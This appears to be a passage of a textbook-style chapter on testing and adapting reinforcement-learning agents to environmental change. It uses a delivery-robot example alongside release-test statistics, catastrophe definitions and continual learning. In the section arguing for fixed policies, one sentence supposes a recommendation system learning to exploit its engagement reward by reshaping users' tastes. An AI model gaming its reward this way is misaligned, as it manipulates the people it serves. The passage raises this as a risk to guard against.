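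Each perturbation should be described equally exactly, so that another person can run the same test. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of robust learning methods with a shared set of tests, records where a change enters the process, what it alters, how it is generated and how large it is. It also records how often the change is redrawn, any schedule it follows, and the random seed.

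She can then divide the changes into groups:

| Change | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bridge holds | 0.8 to 1 | 0.75 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.75 |
| Weight of the parcel | 1 to 5 kg | 5 to 6 kg | 6 to 8 kg |
| Frozen camera | Never | Sometimes | Never |
| Late commands | Never | Never | Sometimes |
| Closed road | Never | Never | Sometimes |

The validation group has its own new kind of change, the frozen camera. She can use it to check whether a revision helps with unfamiliar problems in general, while saving the late commands and the closed road for the test. The drawback of the split is that a robot trained on closed roads would probably handle them better. After the test, she can add the held-out changes to training, but then she needs a new test for the retrained robot.

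Testing each kind of change separately is useful because the kind a method was designed for may not be the one it handles best. Chen, Hu and colleagues froze each trained policy and tested it on a shared grid of perturbations, 273 in all across their experiments. They found that a method's intended use did not reliably predict where it did best. Among methods that learn by interacting with an environment, one trained with randomized physics performed best under changed physics and also under delayed actions. This is encouraging for a designer who cannot list every possible change, but she would need the test to find it out.

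The apparent size of a change also does not show how much harm it will do. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested a robot policy that combines vision and language by having it insert a battery into a computer mouse. Under the largest gravity change, the policy kept 95 per cent of its normal performance. The strongest blur altered the images by just 13 per cent but cut performance to 33 per cent of normal. A change in brightness altered the images seven times as much as the blur and barely reduced performance. *RoboPRO* (2026), another benchmark for robot arms, describes policies that score near the maximum on the standard test but do much worse after modest changes to the camera position, lighting, objects or wording of the instructions.

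Some test conditions should combine changes, since ice, heavy clothing on pedestrians and a low battery can all occur on the same winter day. When Chen, Hu and colleagues combined several changes, two of the strongest methods fell below half their normal scores, and the combination lowered scores more than any single change did. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) tests robot policies under six perturbations, both individually and all at once, at three levels of severity.

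### Who chooses the test, and what to report

The person who trained the robot should not choose the final test. She knows its weaknesses and may avoid them without meaning to, or she may vary the same parameters she varied in training, as Mankowitz and colleagues did.

A simple precaution is to use test conditions that someone else chose. Herremans and colleagues tested their hopper with the torso mass and friction changes from Pinto and colleagues, so that they could not pick the parameters on which their method did best. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* fixes 400 configurations, 10 for each of 40 tasks, before evaluating any policy. These measures prevent researchers from choosing the test after seeing the results, but a developer who knows a published test can still train for it. For a release decision, it is better to have an outside tester who keeps the conditions secret. A courier who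 has worked through several winters in the town might be a good choice, even if she knows nothing about reinforcement learning.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that someone deploying an agent on a physical system usually has no other physical systems to test it on first. They could assemble simulators that resemble the real task, but at the time this was not standard practice and nobody had studied its pitfalls. For the robot, a few supervised trips over another bridge would usefully supplement the simulated tests.

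The report should give the result in the worst condition and the spread of results, as well as the average. If the robot succeeds on 99 per cent of deliveries in nine conditions and 40 per cent in the tenth, its average of 93 per cent would hide a serious problem if the tenth condition lasted all of January. The designer should also separate the spread across conditions from the spread across training runs. Chen, Hu and colleagues trained each method from five random seeds and ran 20 episodes per condition, which is appropriate for comparing methods. But a designer releases one policy, and that policy has to pass regardless of the average across the other training runs.

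Tests may also need more than one measure of success. In a simulated drawer task, a policy trained with domain randomization matched the 99.6 per cent performance of one trained with SPiDR, a method that penalizes uncertain safety outcomes. But the SPiDR policy stayed within the limit on joint strain in 84 per cent of its episodes, while the domain randomization policy did so in none. Chen, Hu and colleagues conclude that higher performance is not evidence that a method is ready for deployment.

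Finally, the report should list what the test left out. One policy considered for *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* accepts a task number instead of a written instruction, so the researchers could not vary the wording. They left this policy out of the main comparison and stated that its combined test had five perturbations instead of six. The delivery robot's report might list vandalism, flooding and changes in what customers want as untested. The operator could use this list to decide when to bring the robot indoors, although it would not make the robot safer in a flood.

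### Eight changes and 21 agents

In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) tested a warning system by applying a fixed set of perturbations to trained policies. They trained 21 agents to run as a simulated cheetah, 11 with the SAC algorithm and 10 with PPO, and then froze the policies. Each agent went through eight separate trials, for 168 in total. The perturbations were noise of 1, 3 or 4 per cent on the actions, noise of 1 or 3 per cent on the observations, a force of 5 or 10 newtons on the torso, and gravity 10 per cent stronger. Each trial lasted 50 episodes, with the perturbation starting at the fifteenth.

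The warning system monitors how well observations and actions predict what happens next. Its main measure, which Hafez and colleagues call bipredictability, is

$$P=\frac{I(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}$$

S is the observation, A the action and S′ the next observation. H measures the uncertainty of each, and I measures how much knowing the observation and action reduces uncertainty about the next observation. P cannot exceed 0.5, and it averaged 0.33 for the undisturbed agents. The system estimated the normal range of P and three related measures from the first 14 episodes. It raised an alarm when any of them moved more than three standard deviations from its mean.

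The system detected 89.3 per cent of the perturbations, while the same rule applied to the agents' reward detected 44.0 per cent. The median delay was 42 measurement windows for the system and 184 for reward. The windows start 50 steps apart, so these delays are roughly 2,100 and 9,200 steps.

These figures describe the warning system and do not show whether any of the 21 policies was fit for release. A trial counted as a detection whether or not the cheetah still ran well, so some of the changes that monitoring reward failed to detect may have done little harm. False alarms could also have raised the detection rate, because a single alarm in any of about 700 windows, on any of the four measures, counted as a detection. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separately analyze false alarms on undisturbed runs, and that they tested the full system in only one environment.

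The eight conditions also cover only four kinds of change, and include no delays, changes in reward or combinations of changes. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that their suite does not exhaust the possible perturbations, whose number is "effectively unbounded" in continuous control. Adding more conditions would not make it exhaustive. A designer can still use a finite suite to estimate a failure rate, provided she says which conditions the estimate covers.

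### What 300 successes can prove

Suppose the tester draws 300 deliveries at random from the test conditions and the robot completes all of them. If its true failure rate is f and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of f that makes this probability 0.05:

$$f=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.0099$$

With no failures in 300 deliveries, the robot's failure rate is below about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in n cases, with n above 30, take about 3/n as the upper limit on its rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call this rule of three very accurate for large n, though the exact bound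 is not hard to compute. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the robot would need about 3,000 deliveries without a failure. A single failure in 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 per cent.

Trials can easily fail to be independent. If the tester ran each of 30 conditions ten times, and the condition largely decided whether the robot succeeded, she would have something closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and the bound would be about 9.5 per cent.

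The result also holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. If only 15 of the 300 deliveries crossed ice, the test alone cannot rule out an 18 per cent failure rate on ice. This matters little if ice is equally rare after release, but in a hard winter the 1 per cent figure would no longer apply. To get a 1 per cent bound for each of six kinds of change, a designer needs about 300 successes in each, or 1,800 in total.

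Now suppose that 5 per cent of real deliveries involve a change that nobody tested, and that the robot always fails when it meets one. The bound on its overall failure rate becomes

$$0.05\times1+0.95\times0.0099\approx0.059$$

or about 6 per cent. With 30,000 successful trials instead of 300, it would still be just over 5 per cent. To promise less than 2 per cent, the designer would have to know that untested changes affect no more than about 1 per cent of deliveries. The test cannot tell her that, so she has to rely on weather records, repair logs and the experience of people who have done the job.

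Assuming that every untested change causes failure is pessimistic, and holding back whole kinds of change from training gives her some basis for a milder assumption. If the robot had failed on 4 of 20 kinds it had never trained on, she might guess that it would fail on a fifth of the kinds nobody listed, which would make the overall figure about 2 per cent. But 20 is a small sample, and because somebody had to think of all 20, they may be more ordinary than the changes nobody thought of.

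### How bad a failure would be

A failure rate counts a late parcel and an injured pedestrian equally. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* offers a way to separate poor results from disastrous ones. In its model, a designer produces an agent and then decides whether to deploy it. The MDP has an additional set of transition probabilities for what happens if she does not deploy it. The value of not deploying is the baseline value, V_∅, and a deployment worth less than V_∅ does harm.

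A robot that knocks over a vase may fall below the baseline without causing a catastrophe, so the definition needs another reference point, the orthogonal value V_⊥. This is the value of a course of events unrelated to what the designer wants. Formally, the events come from the probability distribution with the shortest description as a computer program, and they are independent of the designer's reward function.

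The paper illustrates this with the block-building game Minecraft. Suppose players have spent a long time building a city. A very short program can fill every cell of the world with a random block, or with air, but it cannot describe a city. The orthogonal value is therefore roughly the value of a world in which the city is gone. This is still higher than the value of the worst possible outcome, such as a city built entirely from things the designer hates, because that city would also take a long program to describe.

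Performance V is η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

$$V\le \eta V_\perp+(1-\eta)V_\varnothing$$

At η = 1, the agent has erased the whole difference between the baseline and the orthogonal value, and at η = 0.5 it has erased half. In the paper's example on a 48-by-48 grid, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. About 4.1 of the baseline comes from the good state people have already created, and 3.7 from the improvements they would keep making without the agent.

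A designer could use the paper's definition to build a rule for releasing agents, though the paper doesn't propose one. Suppose human couriers would otherwise make the deliveries, at a value of 5 each, and she sets the orthogonal value at −95. On the icy bridge, the robot averages 4, which is worse than the couriers' 5, so she should not use it there. But 4 is only a hundredth of the way from 5 to −95, and with η = 0.1 the threshold for a catastrophe is a tenth of the way, at −5. She might require the robot to beat the couriers on average and to stay above −5 in every test condition, including the kinds of changes held back from training.

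Comparing the robot with the baseline is often fairer than comparing it with its own best score. A robot whose reward halves in a storm may still be worth using if the couriers do even worse.

The designer should not apply the definition to the overall average alone. In the paper, performance is an expected value that she could state before building the agent. It averages over her uncertainty about the environment and her own preferences, and over the policies her design process might produce. This average can hide a small chance of disaster. A robot with a 99 per cent chance of earning 10 and a 1 per cent chance of −95 has an expected value of 8.95, well above the couriers' 5. A 1 per cent chance is about the smallest that 300 successful trials can rule out, so a designer who fears such an outcome needs many more trials or a separate safeguard.

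The orthogonal value is hard to estimate outside a toy example. Estimating it requires rewards for states that nobody considered when writing the reward function, which may return arbitrary numbers for them, as Alice's did for lava. For a delivery robot, a rough estimate of the worst plausible damage may be more practical.

### When the test stops being a test

Held-out changes lose their value if the designer keeps using them. Suppose she has 20 versions of the robot, each with a true failure rate of 1 per cent of deliveries. Each has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 deliveries without a failure. If she tests all 20 on fresh deliveries and releases one that passes, the chance that at least one passes by luck is about 63 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence applied only to a single version chosen before the test.

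Reusing the same test conditions is worse. If the robot fails with late commands and the designer changes its training until it succeeds, late commands have become training data, even if the learning algorithm never encountered one. *HackAtari* and *AndroidReality* are useful ready-made test sets, but the same can happen to them, because any developer can tune an agent to their published changes. The outside tester should therefore report results rarely, and once the designer has learned from a change, move it to the training or validation group and replace it with another. New kinds of change are harder to find than new parcel weights, so the tester should save them for policies that have already passed the easier tests.

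A tester can also make the changes too severe. If she destroys the bridge and closes the road, every robot fails and she cannot tell a good policy from a bad one. The gap between policies can shrink even when some robots still succeed. In *RobustRLlib*, robust methods led ordinary ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the most severe.

Hidden changes cause a less obvious version of the problem. Irpan and Song propose that a benchmark should have at least one policy that is optimal in all its training and test environments. They show how changing gravity in a simulated robot task can violate this. The robot observes only the positions and velocities of its joints, so without a memory it cannot adjust to the change, just as the delivery robot cannot adjust to ice it cannot detect.

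A release test need not meet this standard, because the designer wants a policy that is good enough in every condition rather than the best in each. She still needs to know what performance was achievable in the changed environment. She can train a second agent directly on it, as Delfosse and colleagues did with Atari games, but their results for Kangaroo show that good performance may still be possible even if that agent fails. A human operator or a simple hand-written program might show that it is.

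If a test condition turns out to be impossible to pass, the tester should not just delete it, because the road and the bridge may really close on the same day. A sensible courier would then wait at the fork or take the parcel back. The robot can do neither because its designer gave it only two actions, so more training would not help until the designer changed the specification.

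## Learning after deployment

A delivery robot that has passed every test can still meet a change that neither its designer nor its tester anticipated. The designer's remaining option is to let the robot learn from the change after deployment. The robot must then notice the change, avoid serious damage while its policy is still wrong, gather experience of the new conditions, update the policy, and keep the skills that the change did not affect. A fixed policy with a memory can do some of this within the range of conditions it was trained on, but learning after deployment changes the policy itself. The designer no longer needs to list the possible changes, but must still make some decisions about each step in advance.

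### How quickly to react

Suppose the chance that the bridge holds drops from 0.95 to 0.5 some time after release and stays there. The bridge is now worth 0 per trip, while the road is still worth 6. The designer did not foresee this, but she programmed the robot to always take the road after the second fall.

On the weakened bridge, the robot falls on half its trips, so it takes four trips on average to reach two falls. Its expected reward on each trip is 6 lower than on the road, so it loses 24 in expected reward compared with taking the road from the start. If nothing has changed, the robot still falls on 5 per cent of its trips. The rule then gives a false alarm after 40 trips on average, and the robot's expected reward on every later trip is 6 instead of 9.

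The designer can make other trade-offs between speed and false alarms:

| Switch to the road after | Average trips to react when p = 0.5 | Expected loss by then | Average trips to a false alarm when p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fall | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| Two falls in total | 4 | 24 | 40 |
| Two falls within three trips | 4.7 | 28 | 225 |
| Two falls in a row | 6 | 36 | 420 |

Requiring the falls to be close together adds little delay but makes false alarms much rarer, because falls from a sound bridge are usually far apart. In a season of 100 trips over a sound bridge, the chance of a false alarm is 96 per cent if any two falls trigger the alarm and 21 per cent if the robot must fall on two consecutive trips.

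Reacting late can still lose less reward than preparing for the worst. The robust policy always takes the road, so it gives up 3 units of reward on every trip while the bridge is sound. After eight such trips, it has lost as much as the robot that counts falls loses when the bridge weakens.

None of these rules detects an improvement. Once the robot has switched to the road, it learns nothing more about the bridge, so it cannot discover that the alarm was false or that someone has repaired the planks. To find out, it has to try the bridge again from time to time. One safe crossing is weak evidence, because it is only 1.9 times as likely on a sound bridge as on the weakened one, but five in a row would be about 25 times as likely.

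An agent can also look for failed predictions instead of low rewards. Balloch built an agent called WorldCloner, which learns rules such as "unlocking the door with the yellow key opens it". It raises an alarm when the same rule fails twice in a row, or when its predictions keep failing in the same state. Two failures are enough in his grid worlds, where an action normally has the same result every time. On the bridge, a rule that predicted a safe crossing would fail on 5 per cent of trips even if nothing had changed, so the designer would again have to choose between slower detection and more false alarms.

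### When the robot cannot learn from its mistakes

The rule is useless if a fall destroys the robot, because it can't fall a second time. On the weakened bridge, the robot would have a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed on its first trip and a 94 per cent chance by its fourth. A fleet that shares its records could switch after losing two robots, provided the robots don't all set out at once. A single robot would need a warning before it falls, such as a slipping wheel, and the designer would have to identify such signs in advance.

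The rule is also useless if the robot no longer observes its rewards after release. In the simulator, the training program reports the result of every trip. On the street, the robot can detect its own falls and already has a reward for them, but its sensors can't detect that customers have started to mind noise. Behdin and colleagues, who want deployed agents to keep learning, acknowledge that an agent without rewards has nothing to learn from and that a deteriorating sensor can corrupt the reward signal. Failed predictions can still raise an alarm in these cases, but they don't show which response would be better.

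After an alarm, the robot could stop, call a person or switch to a simpler policy. Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback policy ready in case a learning agent behaves unexpectedly. But the fallback must also work after the change. Taking the road is a good fallback when the bridge is icy, unless the road is closed too.

### Behaviours prepared in advance

The designer can shorten the time a robot needs to adapt to a change by preparing many ways of doing the task before release. The robot then only has to find one that still works. Cully, Clune and colleagues demonstrated this on a six-legged walking robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015).

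A program used a simulation of the undamaged robot to search for fast gaits of many kinds. It classified each gait by the share of time that each of the six feet spent on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. This gives 5⁶, or 15,625, possible kinds. The program kept the fastest gait it found of each kind, which produced a map of about 13,000 gaits.

The damaged robot first tried the gait with the highest predicted speed in the map. If the gait was slower than predicted, the program lowered its estimates for that gait and similar ones, then tried the most promising of the rest. The program stopped searching once it had tried a gait at least 90 per cent as fast as the best remaining prediction. The robot adapted in less than two minutes to five kinds of damage, including a missing leg, without a list of injuries or a diagnosis. The researchers also applied the method to 14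 kinds of joint damage in a robot arm.

The researchers still had to decide what counted as a different gait. Classifying gaits by their use of each leg worked well for leg damage, because the map was bound to include gaits that hardly used the injured leg. It would not necessarily include one suited to ice. The robot also needed a measurement of its speed after the damage, and it had to survive the gaits that failed.

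*One Solution is Not All You Need* uses reinforcement learning to train a policy with several behaviours in a single environment. An extra input selects which behaviour the policy follows. To make the behaviours differ, the policy receives a bonus, on top of the task reward, when the states it visits reveal which behaviour it is following. It gets this bonus only when its task reward is within a chosen margin of the best achievable. After a change, the agent tries each behaviour for one episode and keeps the one that earns the most reward. In tests with obstacles, forces and failed motors, this generally worked better than relying on a single solution.

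The designer doesn't have to foresee ice, but she does have to guess the margin, which is how much worse than the best solution an alternative can be in normal conditions. At the fork, the bridge is worth 9 in training and the road is worth 6. The road qualifies as an alternative with a margin of 3, but not with a margin of 2, which would leave the robot with nothing to switch to when the bridge weakened.

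### Exploring after a sudden change

An agent without a suitable spare has to explore. Balloch distinguishes three kinds of sudden change by their effect on the best solution. A barrier makes it longer, a shortcut makes it shorter, and a "delta" changes it but keeps its length about the same. His test environments include a grid world in which a different key suddenly opens the door, mazes in which lava becomes deadly or harmless, and a simulated two-legged walker whose thighs become longer. Each agent first learned the original task, then kept learning after the change without being told about it.

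Balloch compared plain PPO with ten versions of it that explore in different ways. The table gives the average number of steps, in millions, that four of the eleven needed to reach 95 per cent of their best performance after the change:

| Method | Different key | Lava becomes deadly | Longer thighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 1.50 | 2.56 | 3.40 |
| NoisyNets: random noise in the network's weights | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.69 |
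| RE3: a bonus for visiting varied states | 1.21 | 0.90 | 4.32 |
| ICM: a bonus for poorly predicted results of its own actions | 1.57 | 7.58 | 4.18 |

He concludes that randomness and variety help most. ICM-style curiosity did badly, possibly because it focuses on effects the agent causes and so may steer the agent away from external changes. The averages leave out runs that never mastered both versions of the task, so they understate the difficulty. Some results also vary widely between runs. PPO's average of 2.56 million steps, for instance, has a reported spread of 2.09 million.

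The measure also works poorly for shortcuts. When lava became harmless, six of the eleven methods had the same adaptation time, 20,500 steps, with no variation. ICM was one of them, although Balloch reports that it did not consistently find the shortcut. This is probably because the old route already earned more than 95 per cent of the possible reward. In a similar maze, agents scored 0.972 before the change and 0.991 with the shortcut. Under the default reward for a grid of that size, the shortcut would reduce the route from about 18 steps to 6.

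### Updating without relearning everything

Exploration supplies new experience, but the agent may use it poorly. Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a model of their environment, called a world model, and train their policies on imagined experience inside it. They store past experience in a memory and normally sample from it at random. If an agent has stored 500,000 steps before a change and 10,000 since, only about 2 per cent of the steps it samples will come from the new conditions.

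Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, demonstrated the problem by adding a ball to an empty arena after an agent had explored it for 500,000 steps. The agent, a version of Dreamer that seeks out new experience, took ten times as long to touch the ball as it did when the ball had been there from the start. Animals do the opposite and investigate an object sooner if it is a new arrival. The remedy is to replay each stored experience i with a probability proportional to

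$$p_i=c\,\beta^{v_i}+(|L_i|+\varepsilon)^\alpha$$

Here v_i is the number of times the agent has already replayed the experience, and L_i is the world model's error on it. The constants c, β, ε and α set the balance between the two terms. With β = 0.7, ten replays reduce the first term to about 3 per cent of its original size. The agent therefore concentrates on experiences that are new or that its model still predicts badly, whatever caused the change. This way of choosing experiences improved interaction with the ball more than sixfold.

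Balloch goes further by training different parts of the agent on different experience. His method trains the world model on a mixture of 80 per cent prioritised and 20 per cent randomly drawn experience. It trains the part that estimates value where its estimates are worst, and the part that chooses actions where those estimates are most reliable. When the walker's thighs shrank from 0.3 to 0.175 metres, the agent adapted about 1.5 times as fast as ordinary Dreamer. The method of Kauvar and colleagues was equally fast in this test, so most of the improvement may come from the prioritised replay that both methods use.

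WorldCloner replaces the neural world model with its list of rules, which it can correct after a single observation. When the yellow key stops working, it deletes the rule that says otherwise and retrains its policy on 60 per cent real and 40 per cent imagined experience. The table gives the number of steps in the real environment that each agent needed to adapt, averaged over three runs:

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
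|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

DreamerV2 never found the shortcut. Its old route still worked, so it got no new experience of lava, and its model continued to predict that lava was deadly. WorldCloner avoided this problem and needed far fewer policy updates, but its rules depend on being given each object's type, colour and position. Somebody must decide which properties to include. Balloch tested the rules only in discrete, deterministic environments.

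Adapting to such simple changes also took many steps. The trained agent could reach the goal in about 18 steps but needed 980,000 to learn to use the other key. Episodes on that grid last at most 640 steps, so this took more than 1,500 attempts. A delivery robot would not stay in service if its first 1,500 attempts after a change went badly.

### Keeping what still works

A neural network uses the same weights for many skills, so training it on new experience can damage old skills. After a winter of practice on ice, for example, the delivery robot might be worse at avoiding pedestrians in summer. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Zuffer, Burke and Harandi, 2025) describes a tradeoff between retaining old knowledge and learning quickly.

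One way to prevent forgetting is to mix old experience with new during training. This needs more and more storage, and Zuffer and colleagues point out that keeping old records can raise privacy problems in fields such as healthcare. Old records can also reinforce behavior that is no longer right. If the bridge has weakened but looks the same as before, records of safe crossings on the dry bridge still train the robot to cross, while records of avoiding pedestrians remain correct. The agent has to separate the two, but nothing in the records marks which ones the change has made obsolete.

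Other methods put new knowledge in new parts of the network or keep the representations of different skills from overlapping. Balloch tried the second approach on a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects. He trained part of the arm's world model to represent named concepts separately, mainly whether particular objects were present. On the training data set, the model identified these concepts with an average accuracy of 91.9 per cent.

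After the arm adapted to a new task, these concepts had changed less than the corresponding parts of models trained without the labels. The arm also adapted more efficiently when it had to grasp a different object or when something blocked its path. It had no clear advantage when only the starting positions changed, and none of the concepts described position. The designer's choice of labels was therefore a prediction about future changes. Balloch's measure of preservation compares the models' internal representations and does not test whether the arm can still do its old task.

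### Should a deployed agent ever stop learning?

All these methods treat a change as an interruption, after which the agent could settle on a policy again. Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed agents should never settle. Their claim applies under two conditions, which they call measurable deployment. The best policy must be impractical to find, because the environment is too complicated for the agent or for the time and computing power available. The agent must also keep receiving a reward signal that its operators can trust. A program that has solved checkers fails the first condition, and a household robot with only occasional feedback may fail the second.

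Researchers have identified four reasons why a deployed agent's world keeps changing. The agent's own actions alter the world, as when a recommendation system shapes its users' tastes. Outside conditions change, people revise the agent's goals, and it meets situations that its training did not include. To decide whether continual learning is worthwhile, they suggest asking whether performance declines without intervention and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or inadequate.

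Behdin and colleagues illustrate the decline with a simulated pendulum whose joint rusts. The agent must swing the pendulum upright and keep it there while friction steadily grows. One agent learned throughout a single run of 250,000 steps. For comparison, the researchers saved its policy every 30,000 steps and ran each saved policy without further learning. With constant friction, the saved policies eventually did as well as the learning agent. With growing friction, they fell behind because they had not learned to push hard enough. The same pattern appeared over 30 runs, though the researchers acknowledge that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

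Their commercial examples are much larger. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. Its developers release an updated model and collect new data every 1.5 to 2 hours. They reported showing 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft began matching drivers and riders with an algorithm that learns online, and it attributed more than $30 million a year in extra revenue to the algorithm.

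These cases support learning after release, but they do not show how much of the improvement would have been lost if learning had stopped once the new system was in place. Cursor's arrangement also resembles very frequent retraining. Behdin and colleagues accept retraining as a form of continual learning and object mainly when people, rather than the agent, decide when to retrain.

Both companies also have more data to learn from than the delivery robot does, and their models' mistakes do less harm. Cursor receives about 25 million requests in 1.5 hours, and a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion. The robot makes a few trips a day and may break if it makes a mistake.

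### The critique of the field's foundations

Bowling and Elelimy question four foundations of the field: the MDP formalism, the goal of a finished policy, judging agents by expected total reward, and using benchmarks that restart after each episode. They argue that if learning must continue, an environment with a fixed optimal policy is the wrong thing to study, because learning would end once the agent found that policy.

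A POMDP can represent the changes as hidden variables. Bowling and Elelimy say they object to the assumptions that accompany both MDPs and POMDPs. Researchers usually assume that an agent can return to earlier states or start again, and modelling the ice as a hidden variable does not remove that assumption. If the bridge collapses, the robot cannot go back and learn what it should have done. This is a fair objection to common learning methods and their guarantees, but a POMDP can still represent a collapsing bridge, since the mathematics allows states from which there is no return.

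Their alternative describes an environment only by the probability of the next observation, given everything that has happened so far and the agent's next action. They would judge an agent by whether it could have done better in the situations it actually reached. For an alternative way of choosing actions, called a deviation, the agent's average regret over T steps is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb E[G_t\mid\text{deviation}]-\mathbb E[G_t\mid\text{agent}]\Big)$$

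G_t is the discounted reward over a fixed number of steps from the situation at time t. Suppose each trip counts separately and the deviation is "always take the road". Over 100 trips after the bridge weakens, the robot that switches after two falls has an average regret of about 0.24, which shrinks as it makes more trips. A robot that never stops using the bridge has an average regret of 6, however many trips it makes.

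The measure does not assume that the environment is stationary, but it barely penalizes permanent damage. If a robot wrecks the bridge on its first trip and takes the road from then on, its average regret also approaches zero, because the road is the best choice in every later situation. Bowling and Elelimy acknowledge that regret cannot rank agents that have reached different situations. A designer would therefore need a separate test for irreversible harm. Estimating regret from experience also requires the agent to choose somewhat randomly, so that it sometimes takes the actions it is being compared against, which leads to more falls on a dangerous bridge.

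### The case for a fixed policy

The strongest reason to freeze a policy is that learning involves mistakes. Balloch's agents could walk into lava repeatedly because the program restarted them each time. Outside a simulator, each mistake harms someone, who may not be the operator. A learning agent also keeps learning to exploit any flaw in its reward. If a recommendation system earns reward for engagement, it may learn to change its users' tastes in ways that make them easier to engage. A frozen policy could do this only to the extent that it had already learned to.

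Forgetting makes the remaining mistakes harder to find. When the operator updates a robot to cope with ice, she also has to check its behaviour elsewhere, because the same update may have changed what it does at a pedestrian crossing.

Release tests are also harder to use when the policy keeps learning, because the bound from 300 successful deliveries applies only to the policy that made them. Each updated policy needs its own 300 deliveries, so weekly updates require 15,600 test deliveries a year.

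Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies are not a safe alternative, because they deteriorate as the world changes or depend on people to intervene. They are right that a hard winter can invalidate a release test even if the policy stays the same. But when a robot with a fixed policy starts to fail, its operator knows that the cause is in the robot's hardware or surroundings, whereas a robot that is still learning may also fail because of a recent update to its policy.

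A designer can get some of the benefits of both by restricting what the agent may learn. She could test the bridge policy and the road policy separately, then let the robot learn only which one to use. She could also train a copy of the robot's policy on the robot's records and release the copy only after it passes the tests. Lyft took a related precaution by alternating between policies in service and comparing the results before adopting the new system everywhere. These restrictions slow the response to a change, and the first leaves the robot with no alternative when both tested policies fail.

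She could instead certify the learning procedure itself. Switching after two falls is a fixed rule for turning past experience into actions, so a tester can treat it as a single policy and measure how well it performs when the bridge weakens. Testers can evaluate more complicated learning procedures in the same way. Behdin and colleagues advise developers to disturb rewards and observations before release to see how well a system adapts, though someone still has to choose the disturbances.
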